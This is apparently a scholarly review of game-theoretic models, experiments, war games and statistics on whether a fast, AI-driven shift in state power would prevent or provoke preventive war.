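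An open announcement can give a rival the chance to attack before power shifts. Benson and Smith cite the NATO summit of April 2008, where the alliance confirmed that Georgia would eventually join but left the next discussion until December. Russia sent troops into Georgia in August. Separatist conflicts inside Georgia also played a part, but the timing fits their argument that the danger is greatest when a shift looks close but is not yet complete.

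The allies can respond to this danger by slowing down. Benson and Smith find that the allies do better at the highest speed that is still peaceful than at speeds somewhat above it. Only a state that is very likely to finish first gains from rushing.

The other response is secrecy, as in the Franco-Russian alliance of 1894. Benson and Smith treat a secret alliance as one with a very high r. In their model the target always sees an attempt, so they leave out the attacks that mere suspicion of a hidden build-up can provoke.

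### Bargaining over power itself

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state that wants to avoid war doesn't limit its own rise. In his two-period model, two states divide both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. By giving up some of these resources today, the rising state limits what it can demand tomorrow. If such transfers are possible, war never happens in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift would have been.

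His examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was on course to overtake the British navy, and the treaty limited both countries' fleets, along with those of Japan, France and Italy. It involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

Chadefaux also explains why such deals can fail. A state can't give back knowledge or experience, although he thinks these matter mostly in combination with material resources, which it can give up. For AI, those resources would presumably include chips and data centres. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, arrive all at once, so there may be no concession of the right size. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others. Domestic opponents may also object. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a later naval agreement.

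Differences in patience can also raise the risk of war when the same resources bring both power and other benefits. A rising state that cares little about the future may refuse to give up present gains to reassure a more patient rival. Chadefaux suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, since he expects autocrats to take a longer view. He adds that this is hard to test because patience is hard to measure.

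A fast shift leaves less time to agree on limits and check that both sides respect them. Fleets were easier to limit because warships take years to build. But the two sides can still reach a deal when the shift is fast. Chadefaux also cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which Soviet bargaining power would have jumped as soon as the missiles in Cuba became operational, and the two sides avoided war by negotiating over the missiles themselves.

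### Time spent at risk

A simpler argument for speed is that a long shift leaves more time for something to go wrong, such as an accident, a crisis or the arrival of a reckless leader. Frendem and colleagues find that such hazards widen the range of conditions under which a power shift can end in war, but also the range under which a grand bargain is possible.

Suppose the risk of war is 1 percent a year during a shift that takes 20 years. The total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 percent. A six-month shift with the same yearly risk would carry a total risk of about 0.5 percent. Since 20 years is 40 times as long as six months, the fast shift would be equally dangerous only if the rate of risk were about 40 times as high, which amounts to a 33 percent chance of war over a full year.

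A 40-fold increase is probably unlikely for accidents, but it is more plausible for preventive war, which starts with a decision that can be made in a moment. In Powell's model, a slow shift can carry no risk of war while a fast one of the same size makes war certain. Multiplying a yearly rate by the length of the shift cannot capture this difference.

The sum also leaves out the risk before the shift begins. If rivals see a six-month leap coming five years before it starts, and the risk of war is 3 percent in each of those years, the total risk reaches 14 percent before the leap begins. If the risk during the leap is 10 percent a year, the total rises to about 18.5 percent, slightly more than for the slow shift.

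The risk after the shift matters just as much. A fair comparison must cover the same 20 years, and a six-month shift is followed by 19.5 years under the new balance of power. At 0.5 percent a year, the risk of war over those years is about 9 percent. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the fast shift would carry the same 18 percent total risk as the slow one, even with no extra danger before or during the change. In this calculation, finishing early lowers the total risk only if the annual risk is lower under the new balance than during the shift.

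## What is left to bargain over once the shift is complete

In the bargaining model, a completed shift in power moves the bargaining range but doesn't eliminate it, so the claim that nothing is left to fight over isn't quite right. Once the weaker state's chance of winning has settled at q, it will accept any share of the prize down to q − c<sub>A</sub>, and the stronger state will let it keep any share up to q + c<sub>B</sub>.

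| Situation | Weaker state's chance of winning | Its cost of war | Stronger state's cost of war | Least it would accept | Most it can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After a large shift | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After an extreme shift | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the last row, fighting is worth −0.05 to the weaker state, so it would rather hand over everything than go to war. The stronger state expects 0.93 from a war, so it will not leave its rival more than 0.07. If the weaker state held 0.7 before the shift, it now loses at least nine-tenths of that even in peace.

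As long as both sides know these numbers, they don't go to war. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) shows that this holds for any fixed balance of power, however lopsided. The state that is content with the present division offers the other just enough that fighting would gain it nothing more. War is still possible if the two sides disagree about the numbers or care about something the numbers don't include.

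### An advantage that nobody has tested

Suppose the weaker state believes that its chance of winning is higher than 0.05. It will reject any offer worth less than what it expects to get from war, and the stronger state won't offer more than 0.07. Once the weaker state puts its chance above 0.17, no offer is acceptable to both. An error of more than 12 percentage points is therefore enough for war. That margin equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting, so if those costs were lower, a smaller error could cause war.

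A mistake of this size is easy to imagine when the advantage comes from a technology that no one has used in battle, but it also happens with ordinary armies. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, notes that Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities, on a widely used index, when it invaded in 2022. Most analysts expected a quick Russian victory, but the attack on Kyiv failed and the war was still going on two years later. The imbalance was also at least three to one between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939 and between the United States and Japan in 1941.

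Debs explains how both sides in such a pair can be optimistic without being irrational. In his model, the two states bargain twice, and a war in the first round may or may not be decisive. Each is unsure of the other's capabilities and of its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the costs of fighting. The strong state makes a harsh offer because it hopes that its opponent will collapse in the first battle and that it will never have to concede anything again. The weak state refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and then outlast an enemy with little will to fight a long war. A breakthrough in weapons might remove the uncertainty about capabilities, but the weak state could still hope that its enemy lacked resolve.

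Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states are on average more prudent when they are less sure how a war would turn out. An untested advantage may therefore make both sides hesitate. The situation is more dangerous when the weaker side feels confident than when it feels unsure.

### When the division of benefits lags behind power

A very fast shift changes who would win a war well before anyone has redrawn a border or rewritten a treaty. Powell's model is about this gap. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and either can attack instead of answering. Both know who would probably win, but neither knows how costly the other would find a war. Let g be the difference between a state's chance of winning and the share it now holds. If each side thinks the other's cost could equally well be anything from nothing to the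 value of the whole territory, the chance of war is

$$g - g^2 \ \text{ if } g \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{4} \ \text{ if } g \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the weaker state still holds 0.7 after its chance of winning has dropped to 0.4, the gap is 0.3 and the chance of war is 21 percent. If its chance of winning has dropped to 0.05, the chance of war is 25 percent. With that same chance of winning, if it has already given up all but 0.1, the chance of war is a little under 5 percent.

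In these wars, the stronger state attacks because it holds much less than it could win. The weaker state could prevent an attack by offering enough territory, but it chooses not to. Suppose that the weaker state's cost of war is 0.5 and that the stronger state would have a 0.95 chance of winning. Offering 0.95 of the territory would rule out an attack, but the weaker state does better on average by offering 0.7. The stronger state will then attack if its cost of war is below 0.25, so the weaker state accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

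Powell points out that the ceiling of one quarter depends on the assumption about costs. His more robust finding is that war is least likely when each side's share of the benefits matches its power, whether or not the two sides are equally powerful. The risk is zero if the gap between share and power is smaller than the lowest cost that either side could have. He suspects that statistical studies of power and war contradict one another partly because they ignore how the states had already divided the benefits.

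The formula alone doesn't show that a slow shift is safer, even though the division can keep up with it. Suppose the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 comes in three equal steps, the states adjust their shares after each one, and at each step they are just as unsure of each other's costs. Each step then carries a 9 percent risk of war, or about 25 percent over all three, slightly more than the 21 percent for a single jump. Slowness helps if both sides know that any war would cost each of them at least 0.1. Steps of 0.1 are then too small for anyone to fight over, but a jump of 0.3 is large enough. Powell holds power fixed, so applying his model to a shift in power stretches it, but the result suggests that a sudden shift is worse mainly when small changes would have carried no risk.

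Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, also find that a mismatch between military power and the division of benefits causes war. A very unequal pair of states can be as peaceful as an equal pair if benefits are divided as unequally as power. In their basic model, the states can't negotiate within a period. They either accept the present division or fight, and the cost of war varies at random. When there is no future to consider, the chance of war equals the gap between power and benefits. A gap of 0.65 would mean a 65 percent chance of war, compared with 25 percent when the states can bargain. The danger after a completed shift therefore depends a good deal on whether the two governments can renegotiate quickly. Herrera and colleagues add that looking ahead usually makes states more aggressive, because the winner of one war is better placed for the next.

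### Taking first and letting the victim decide

The stronger state can seize what it wants and present its rival with a fait accompli instead of waiting for an offer. Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) models this choice. As Hastey's *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2020) describes the model, one state is satisfied with the present division of some good and the other is not. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or seize part of the good, and the balance of power stays the same throughout.

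The bargaining range shows why seizing territory can be attractive. Suppose the shift reduces the weaker state's chance of winning a war to 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. A weaker state that bargains well will concede only the 0.5 its rival could get by fighting. But the rival can seize up to 0.7, because the weaker state would rather keep 0.3 than fight. Seizing first is therefore worthwhile if the operation costs less than 0.2. The weaker state might offer 0.6 to prevent this, but the stronger one can't easily promise not to seize the rest later. An article in War on the Rocks likewise describes Tarar's fait accompli as the result of a commitment problem.

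After the extreme shift, the stronger state has less to gain by seizing the prize, because negotiation would already raise its share to 0.93. It would seize the remaining 0.07 only if its losses from doing so were smaller than that, or if it didn't want to wait for talks.

The victim accepts a loss when what it has left is worth at least as much as a war to recover the rest. After the extreme shift, this is true of any loss. *Salami Tactics* (2021) adds a reason to accept that depends less on the odds of winning. Before the seizure, the aggressor would have had to start the confrontation, but afterwards the victim has to, and it would be the one starting any war to undo the change. This may help explain Dan Altman's finding that states gain territory more successfully by fait accompli than by threats.

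A grab leads to war if it takes more than the victim will tolerate, and the aggressor may not know where that limit is. Powell discusses an early model by Fearon in which one state presents another with a fait accompli. The chance of war in this model doesn't depend on the balance of power, because a stronger state is harder to resist but also takes more. Under Powell's assumptions about costs, a state whose own cost of war is 0.5 does best to take a share 0.25 larger than its chance of winning. It then runs a 25 percent risk of war whether its chance of winning is 0.5 or 0.7.

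This pattern breaks down when the advantage is overwhelming. A state with a 0.95 chance of winning can't take 1.2 times the prize, so it takes all of it, and the victim fights only if its cost of war is below 0.05, which has a 5 percent chance. The claim that a completed shift brings peace holds up well in this case, and better than in Powell's bargaining model, because the weaker state can no longer gamble on a stingy offer.

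But the prospect of such a grab makes the period before the shift more dangerous. Hastey adds shifting power to the model and finds that preventive war becomes more likely when the rising state can seize things, because continued bargaining is then worth less to the declining state. In the running example, a declining state that expects the largest possible grab will fight if its chance of winning is going to fall below about 0.66, instead of 0.46. Letting the rising state make all the demands has the same effect.

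### When giving in doesn't buy safety

So far the weaker state has lost only part of a prize, but its rulers may also expect to lose their positions or their lives. Suppose that they are sure to fall if they yield, but would survive if they won a war. After the extreme shift, war gives them a 5 percent chance of survival, while yielding gives them none. If they value their own survival at more than 2.4 times the whole prize, they will fight even when yielding would let them keep the full 0.07. That threshold is high in a dispute over a border province, but perhaps not for a dictator who expects to be executed.

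The stronger state could promise to leave the regime alone, but it may struggle to make that promise believable. Debs recalls that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and that NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him in 2011. When John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had good reason to be sceptical.

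Todd Sechser argues that this kind of distrust leads weak states to fight to look tough, a problem he calls "Goliath's curse". Debs is unconvinced, partly because Sechser has to assume that the weak state expects further confrontations and the strong one doesn't. In Debs's model, a weak state that can't trust later promises asks for more at the start, and distrust alone is not a compelling explanation for war. His answer works less well after an extreme shift, because the stronger state would rather fight than grant more than 0.07 at any point.

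The stronger state may also prefer war to any settlement if conquest brings something that submission can't, such as never having to guard against its rival again. If that were worth 0.1, war would be worth 1.03 to the stronger state, more than the entire prize, and it would attack even a rival that had already surrendered everything in dispute. Debs uses Iraq to illustrate the weaker side's position. If Saddam Hussein expected an American attack whether or not he cooperated with weapons inspectors, he gained nothing by cooperating. Low losses from fighting are not enough by themselves to cause war. If the stronger state's losses fell from 0.02 to zero, the most its rival could expect would drop from 0.07 to 0.05, and the rival would still prefer giving up everything to being conquered.

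States may be better off overall when conquest is very easy than when attackers have only a moderate advantage. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they have to spend heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do occur are larger, longer and more destructive. As attacking becomes easier still, their overall welfare rises again. But welfare here takes arms spending and destruction into account, so it can be high even when a war occurs, if the conquest is quick.

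### A lead that will not last

All of this assumes that the shift is permanent. If the stronger state expects its rival to catch up, it becomes a declining state itself, and it is in a far better position to fight than its rival ever was.

Suppose the leading state would win a war now with a chance of 0.95 but expects that chance to fall to 0.6 within a year. With the same costs as in the extreme case and a discount factor of 0.9, war now is worth 0.93 to it. The best peace deal it can trust its rival to keep gives it the whole prize this year and 0.7 a year after that, which is worth 0.73 overall, so it attacks. It would attack if it expected its chance to fall below about 0.82, so even a modest loss of its lead is enough. A lead that lasts longer may only delay the attack until shortly before the rival catches up. A state that reached AGI first might have the same motive for attacking to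 preserve its monopoly.

The weaker state can't credibly promise restraint once it has recovered, but it might deter an attack by threatening a long and costly war. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) study this kind of deterrence in a model where war is a series of battles and the two sides can negotiate between battles. A side that attacks by surprise risks nothing in that battle, while its victim may collapse. This first-strike advantage has the same effect as an instantaneous power shift, because if a state decides not to strike first, its opponent may.

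Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large, rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war. Peace holds if each side can credibly threaten to keep fighting after a surprise attack until the attacker has lost more than it gained. The threat often isn't credible, because after an attack both sides would rather settle quickly. A state that would accept any terms is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its readiness to give in keeps the peace when its rival's lead is permanent, but when the lead is temporary, it leads the rival to expect a short war with few losses.

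The evidence suggests that states use such windows less often than this reasoning predicts. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) drops the standard assumption that governments know how power will change. In its model, governments estimate the change from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and keep revising the estimate. Commitment problems can still cause war in this model, but less often, and a sudden shift in one state's favour is less dangerous than earlier theories suggested. The paper's statistical tests on power shifts and interstate wars support the model.

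In the numerical example, doubt about whether the rival will catch up can keep the stronger state from attacking. Suppose the stronger state must decide once and for all whether to attack, and can go on collecting the whole prize if the rival doesn't catch up. It will then attack only if it puts the chance of the rival catching up above about 26 percent.

Bas and Schub's finding is the best reason to think that a newly dominant state would hold back, but it may apply less well to a shift that takes months. Governments in their model learn from the record of past capabilities, and a technological leap has little such record. That could leave the leader very unsure how long its lead would last, which favours peace. But the leader might rely on forecasts instead, and if most experts said that rivals would catch up within a year, it would have little doubt left and so less reason to hold back.

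### A peace on the stronger side's terms

The claim holds in a narrower form. A completed shift removes the motive for preventive war if both sides recognize the new balance and expect it to last. The risk of other wars is also low only if the weaker state quickly gives up what the stronger state could take by force, or the stronger state takes it without misjudging how much the weaker state will tolerate. The stronger state must also care more about getting concessions than about getting rid of its rival. Speed doesn't directly help meet any of these conditions, and it makes the new balance harder to recognize and opens the whole gap between each state's power and the benefits it receives at once.

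Even when all the conditions hold, the weaker state in the extreme example goes from holding 0.7 of what it values to holding 0.07 or less, and it keeps that much only because a war would harm its rival slightly. People in the weaker state would probably consider this surrender, even though a count of wars would treat it as peace because there was no fighting.

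## Laboratory experiments, survey experiments and war games

The models describe what perfectly calculating states would do. To see how people behave, researchers have put them in the position of a declining state. Students bargained for small sums, members of the public read about an imagined dispute, and other participants joined simulated government meetings. None of these studies varied how much time the declining side had to react. They provide more evidence on whether people fight when they see a decline coming and on what happens once power has shifted.

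### Paying students to fight a preventive war

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned the commitment problem into a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, cancels any earlier deal and gives the winner all 20 tokens from the two stages. In the basic version, the declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second.

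Attacking early is therefore worth 11 tokens on average (80 percent of 20, minus 5). Peace is worth at most 10, because the rising player can give away everything in the first stage but can't commit to giving anything in the second. By then a fight would be worth only 1 token to the declining player, so that player would do better to keep the 10 and accept nothing more. A declining player who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk will always attack at once.

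The experiment had seven versions, with 470 students in Nanjing playing 20 rounds each.

| Version of the game | Value of attacking early (tokens) | What theory predicts | Share of rounds with a preventive war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player can make binding promises | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | 11 | War | 28.9% |
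| Same partner in all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 15 | War | 71.8% |

Without binding promises, the chance of war rose gradually, from 27 percent when an attack was worth 7 tokens to 72 percent when it was worth 15. In theory, it should jump from zero to certainty once an attack is worth more than 10 tokens. The commitment problem made people more likely to fight, but a shift small enough to be safe in theory still led to many wars, and many pairs stayed at peace despite a larger one.

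Some of the unexpected wars were about fairness. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough to keep the peace, but many declining players turned down anything less than 10, half of the total. Rising players learned to offer 10. Only 7.8 percent of those offers led to war, and by the later rounds war had almost disappeared. Binding promises helped less than one might expect because in 42 percent of rounds rising players promised less than the 11 tokens that an attack was worth.

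Two minutes of non-binding chat roughly halved the rate of war. Many pairs agreed to split the total equally, either with 5 tokens in each stage or with 10 in the first and none in the second. Simply announcing a plan for the second stage had no measurable effect. Abbink and colleagues take the result as evidence that diplomacy can help, but only to a degree.

The lower rate among fixed partners is harder to apply to states, which cannot repeat a lasting shift in power. The fixed pairs went through the same shift 20 times, so a player could punish a stingy partner in one round and benefit in the next.

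The stakes were also tiny. In the three main versions, students earned about 10 dollars on average, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The comparisons between versions are therefore more useful than the rates. They suggest that how destructive a war would be matters a great deal. This is reassuring for nuclear-armed rivals, as long as they don't believe a limited strike would do them little harm.

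### When the future matters more

Dustin Tingley's laboratory experiment *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) used a game with no fixed end and varied how much the later rounds counted. Abbink and colleagues report that players fought more preventive wars when later rounds counted for more. In many other games, people cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other, but in this one, giving the future more weight gave the declining player more to lose from its decline.

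In the inequality for preventive war, raising the discount factor has the same effect as shortening the period in which the rising state can still offer compensation. Tingley's finding therefore gives some indirect support to the standard view that faster shifts are more dangerous, at least when the declining side can act before power changes.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tried to separate the two main explanations for war, the commitment problem and private information (facts that only one side knows). The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. So people may fight over a coming decline even when neither side is hiding anything. Quek's result doesn't settle what they would do if they couldn't tell whether power was shifting, as in the models of hidden build-ups.

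### Fighting after the odds have changed

The second stage of Abbink and colleagues' game is a rare test of the claim that a completed shift in power leaves no reason to fight. Attacking at that point was worth 1 token on average, and the rising player's two offers never added up to less than 3, so a declining player could expect to end up with less by fighting. In the basic version, 11 percent of those who reached the second stage fought anyway, almost always because they had received less than half of the total. In the version with chat, 4.4 percent fought.

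Most people accepted the new balance, but the 11 percent probably understates the danger after a sudden shift. These players had already chosen peace once, and most had already received a generous first offer. If the shift had come before any bargaining, the rising player would have had no reason to be generous. In the second stage of the basic version, rising players offered less than half a token on average. In experiments where one person proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, people often reject offers that low.

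Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, studied a slow reversal of power. They put 296 students in Jinan, China, into fixed pairs for 21 periods. The established player started with 80 percent of the pair's combined strength and lost 3 percentage points each period, until the rising player had 80 percent. In every period, the two shared a sum of money equally unless one of them challenged. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the money, cost the challenger another 1 percent, and divided the rest according to strength.

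The challenges in this game were not preventive wars, because they did nothing to slow the rival's rise. The game shows what happens when the division of benefits doesn't match the balance of power and the players can't renegotiate it. With 80 percent of the strength, a player could get 71 percent of the money by challenging, compared with 50 percent in peace. Self-interested players would challenge whenever they were strong enough to gain. The established player would therefore challenge in the first eight periods and the rising player in the last eight, so 76 percent of periods would have conflict.

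| How the shared sum changed | Periods with conflict | Established player's challenge rate, first eight periods | Rising player's challenge rate, last eight periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shrank | 73.7% | 77.9% | 86.2% |
| It stayed the same | 67.8% | 67.8% | 89.5% |
| It grew | 58.4% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

These results support only half of the claim that a large advantage keeps the peace, because the imbalance deterred the weaker player from challenging but encouraged the stronger one. In the first period, when the rising player had 20 percent of the strength, it challenged in 4 to 14 percent of pairs, depending on the version, while the established player challenged in 56 to 83 percent. An advantage of 80 to 20 is also well short of overwhelming, and none of these experiments tested a larger one.

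The differences between the rows are surprising, because a self-interested player would behave the same way in all three. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some people dislike causing waste, and that established players hold back when they expect their rival to return the favour later. If the sum is growing, most of the money arrives after the rival has become stronger, so the rival's goodwill matters more. Pairs that had a conflict in the first period had one in 78 percent of later periods, compared with 38 percent for pairs that began in peace. Part of this gap may reflect how aggressive the players already were.

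If advanced AI made both rivals much richer, the same reasoning would favour peace. But this game guaranteed each player half of the growth unless someone challenged, and a state losing an AI race has no such guarantee. A shift completed within months would also leave that state little time to earn its rival's goodwill.

Jiang and colleagues also surveyed 813 Americans, who thought conflict between the United States and China was more likely over the next decade if the world economy slowed. The survey measured what people expect, which may differ from what they would support.

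### What the public of a declining state would support

In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Dustin Tingley later asked Americans about shifting power in a more realistic setting. The 1,372 respondents read about an island divided between the United States and another country. The other country was expected to become either slightly or much more powerful over time, and it now wanted a small part of the American territory. Respondents chose whether the United States should give up that land or refuse and risk a conflict. Some also read that both countries would publicly agree to the new division.

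Among respondents who had read nothing about a public agreement, those who expected a large shift in power were significantly more likely to reject the proposal. Among those who read that there would be an agreement, the size of the shift made no detectable difference. In theory, the agreement should have had no effect because it was unenforceable.

The respondents explained their choices in their own words, and Tingley used a statistical model to sort the explanations into topics. The most common explanation was that the United States should use its advantage while it still had one. This came up more often when the expected shift was large, and the costs of war and the possibility of negotiating came up less often. Many people reasoned much as the theory assumes, but a large minority thought mainly about costs or looked for alternatives to force.

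A second group of 1,388 people read a version in which the United States had already become stronger and could demand more of the territory, and most didn't want it to. A large gain in power made respondents somewhat more willing, but only because the text also mentioned that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division. Without that line, support for demanding more territory vanished.

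People who expect other countries to exploit their strength may therefore be reluctant to see their own country do the same. If so, the public of a declining state may overestimate the danger from its rival. By contrast, the students in Nanjing who were rising players, with money at stake, kept almost everything once they could.

The students also ignored announced plans, while Tingley's respondents trusted a public agreement. This may be because the students knew the plans weren't binding and had seen other players break them, whereas the respondents were judging a single imaginary treaty and had nothing to lose. Governments have plenty of experience with broken agreements, so they may behave more like the students.

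Tingley varied the size of the shift but gave no dates. Respondents who read that the other country would become much more powerful could have imagined a change over two years or over thirty, so the survey can't separate a large shift from a fast one.

### A simulated meeting about a race to AGI

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises called Day After AGI. Each simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where senior officials work out what to recommend to the president. Predd and colleagues summarise six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted the government's support.

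In the first part of the scenario, the United States faced a possible decline, and in the second it was perhaps about to gain the advantage. Participants often recommended investing more, loosening energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind also wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

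The discussions support one part of the claim about reaction time. Participants learned of the Chinese programme from intelligence reports at the outset, but they still had to judge whether its timetable was realistic, whether the American company's claim was true, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to answer such questions quickly. A real government would first have to discover the programme.

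But doubt didn't always make people cautious. The participants who made aggressive proposals that would have bypassed normal procedures believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first. So a government's normal pace may be a poor guide to how fast it would act if it thought it was about to lose permanently.

Because every group received the same scenario, the exercise can't show that a shorter deadline makes people more aggressive. People who already favoured tough action may have been more inclined to believe that time was short. The exercise also had no team advising China's leaders, so it can't show whether they would have attacked to stop an American lead.

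### An experiment that would test reaction time

In all of these laboratory games, the declining player can act before its odds of winning fall. Testing the claim that a fast shift in power prevents war requires a game in which an attack can come after those odds have fallen.

The basic version of Abbink and colleagues' game could be adapted for this. Let a be the chance that an attack arrives before power shifts, and let F be the number of tokens that the rising player can hand over before then. An attack is worth 11 tokens if it arrives in time and 1 if it is late, or 1 + 10a on average. The best peace is worth F, as long as F is at least 1. The declining player therefore gains by attacking when

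$$1 + 10a > F.$$

A faster shift lowers both a, the chance that an attack arrives in time, and F, the number of tokens the rising player can hand over. Lowering a makes an attack less attractive, but lowering F makes it more attractive. In the original game F is 10, so an attack is worthwhile only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of arriving in time. If the shift is so fast that F falls to 2, an attack is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 10 percent. In this example, a shift slightly too fast for the declining state to stop wouldn't be enough to keep the peace, because the state would still attack unless it was nearly certain to be too late.

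To find out whether people behave this way, an experimenter could run the game in real time. An attack would arrive 30 seconds after a player ordered it. The shift would finish 15 seconds, one minute or five minutes after its first sign, depending on the group. Some rounds would have a false sign and no shift, so that players could also attack by mistake. The experimenter would first keep F the same in every group, to isolate the effect of reaction time, and then let F shrink as the shift got faster.

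The most important comparison is between warned and unwarned players. Half of each group should know before the round starts that a shift may be coming and be able to order an attack in advance. If unwarned players rarely fight in the 15-second version but warned players attack before the first sign appears, then speed protects a rising state only when its rival doesn't see the danger coming. If warned players also hold back, the claim about reaction time is stronger than most of the models suggest. The experimenter should count wars before and after the shift separately, since speed might only delay some of them.

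An experiment that tested three speeds of power shift, each with and without a warning, would need six groups. Abbink and colleagues had 80 players in each of their two main comparison groups, which was enough to detect a difference between war rates of 57 and 41 percent. Six groups of that size would require 480 players, about as many as they recruited in total.

A war game could also vary time by giving some groups a three-month timetable and others a three-year one, and it could add a team to represent the rival government. It would need more than six runs. If three of six groups recommended an attack, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they were exactly the three with the short timetable, even if the timetable had no effect.

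## Statistics on power shifts, overwhelming advantage and war

Historical records show what governments did when they faced the real stakes of war, which experiments can't reproduce. Researchers typically list every pair of states in every year since 1816, along with each state's measured strength and whether a conflict began between them. They then look for conditions under which conflict was more common. However, the records contain very few power shifts as fast as the one AI might cause.

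In the widely used Correlates of War data, a war is a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A militarised dispute is any incident in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A raid to stop a rival's weapons programme is a preventive war in the broad sense, but it would usually appear in these data as a dispute, in the same category as a naval show of force.

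### How researchers measure power

Most of these studies measure power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. A state's score is the average of its shares of six world totals: population, urban population, energy consumption, iron and steel production, military personnel and military spending. The online course text *The Balance of Power and War* says it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use CINC.

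The index has serious flaws. Avey points out in *Tempting Fate* (2019) that it ranks the Soviet Union above the United States from 1971 to 1988, when the Soviet Union was falling far behind economically and militarily. One reason is that it gives a lot of weight to steel production and very little to quality. In 1967 Israel's score was a fifth of Egypt's, yet Israel defeated Egypt and its allies in six days. The index leaves out nuclear weapons, and a breakthrough in AI would barely affect it at first, except through data centres' electricity use.

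### How often power shifts quickly

Debs and Monteiro counted three cases between 1816 and 2007 in which power shifted by more than 10 percent in a year between major powers at peace with each other. When they measured military effort alone, the count rose to 111. Large shifts within a year therefore happen mostly because a state decides to arm.

Three cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if all three had passed peacefully, the true share of such shifts that lead to war could be as high as 63 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The 111 military shifts are harder to interpret because states often arm when they already expect a war.

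The balance of power between two states usually changes little in a year. A companion chapter of the course text, *Commitment Problems*, measures a shift as the proportional change in the ratio between two states' CINC scores, so a change from 2:1 to 1.8:1 is a shift of 0.1. Among pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting each other, the median yearly shift from 1816 to 2010 was 0.05 and the mean was 0.08.

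These figures are much smaller than the shifts in the bargaining models. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the pair's combined score. A median year would then lower a declining state's chance from 0.70 to 0.69, and at that rate the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 in the running example would take about 24 years. In that example, war is certain if the chance falls from 0.7 to below 0.46 within one year. On the measure used for the figures above, that is a shift of more than 0.63, over twelve times the median, so ordinary years provide little evidence about shifts that large.

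### Whether rising states get attacked

*Commitment Problems* finds that disputes are more common in the year before a larger shift. The relationship is statistically significant, but the effect is negligible in practice. The test also uses the shift that followed as a stand-in for the shift governments expected, which assumes they had very good foresight.

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), found that growth rates had little effect on the risk of war. They argue that this is because both sides can see steady growth coming, so the rising state asks for more as it gains strength, the declining state gives way, and grievances never build up. They also argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. The largest wars began as smaller ones that other powers then joined, as when Austria's war on Serbia grew into the First World War.

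This finding is not very reassuring about a shift within months, which leaves little time for concessions.

A better test would use what governments expected at the time. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson 2015) approximates those expectations with a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power. It finds that a state was more likely to be the target of a new war when its expected future chance of winning was higher. This supports the standard theory more directly than a general link between power shifts and war would, because it also identifies who attacked whom. But rising states sometimes start wars themselves. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) gives Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples.

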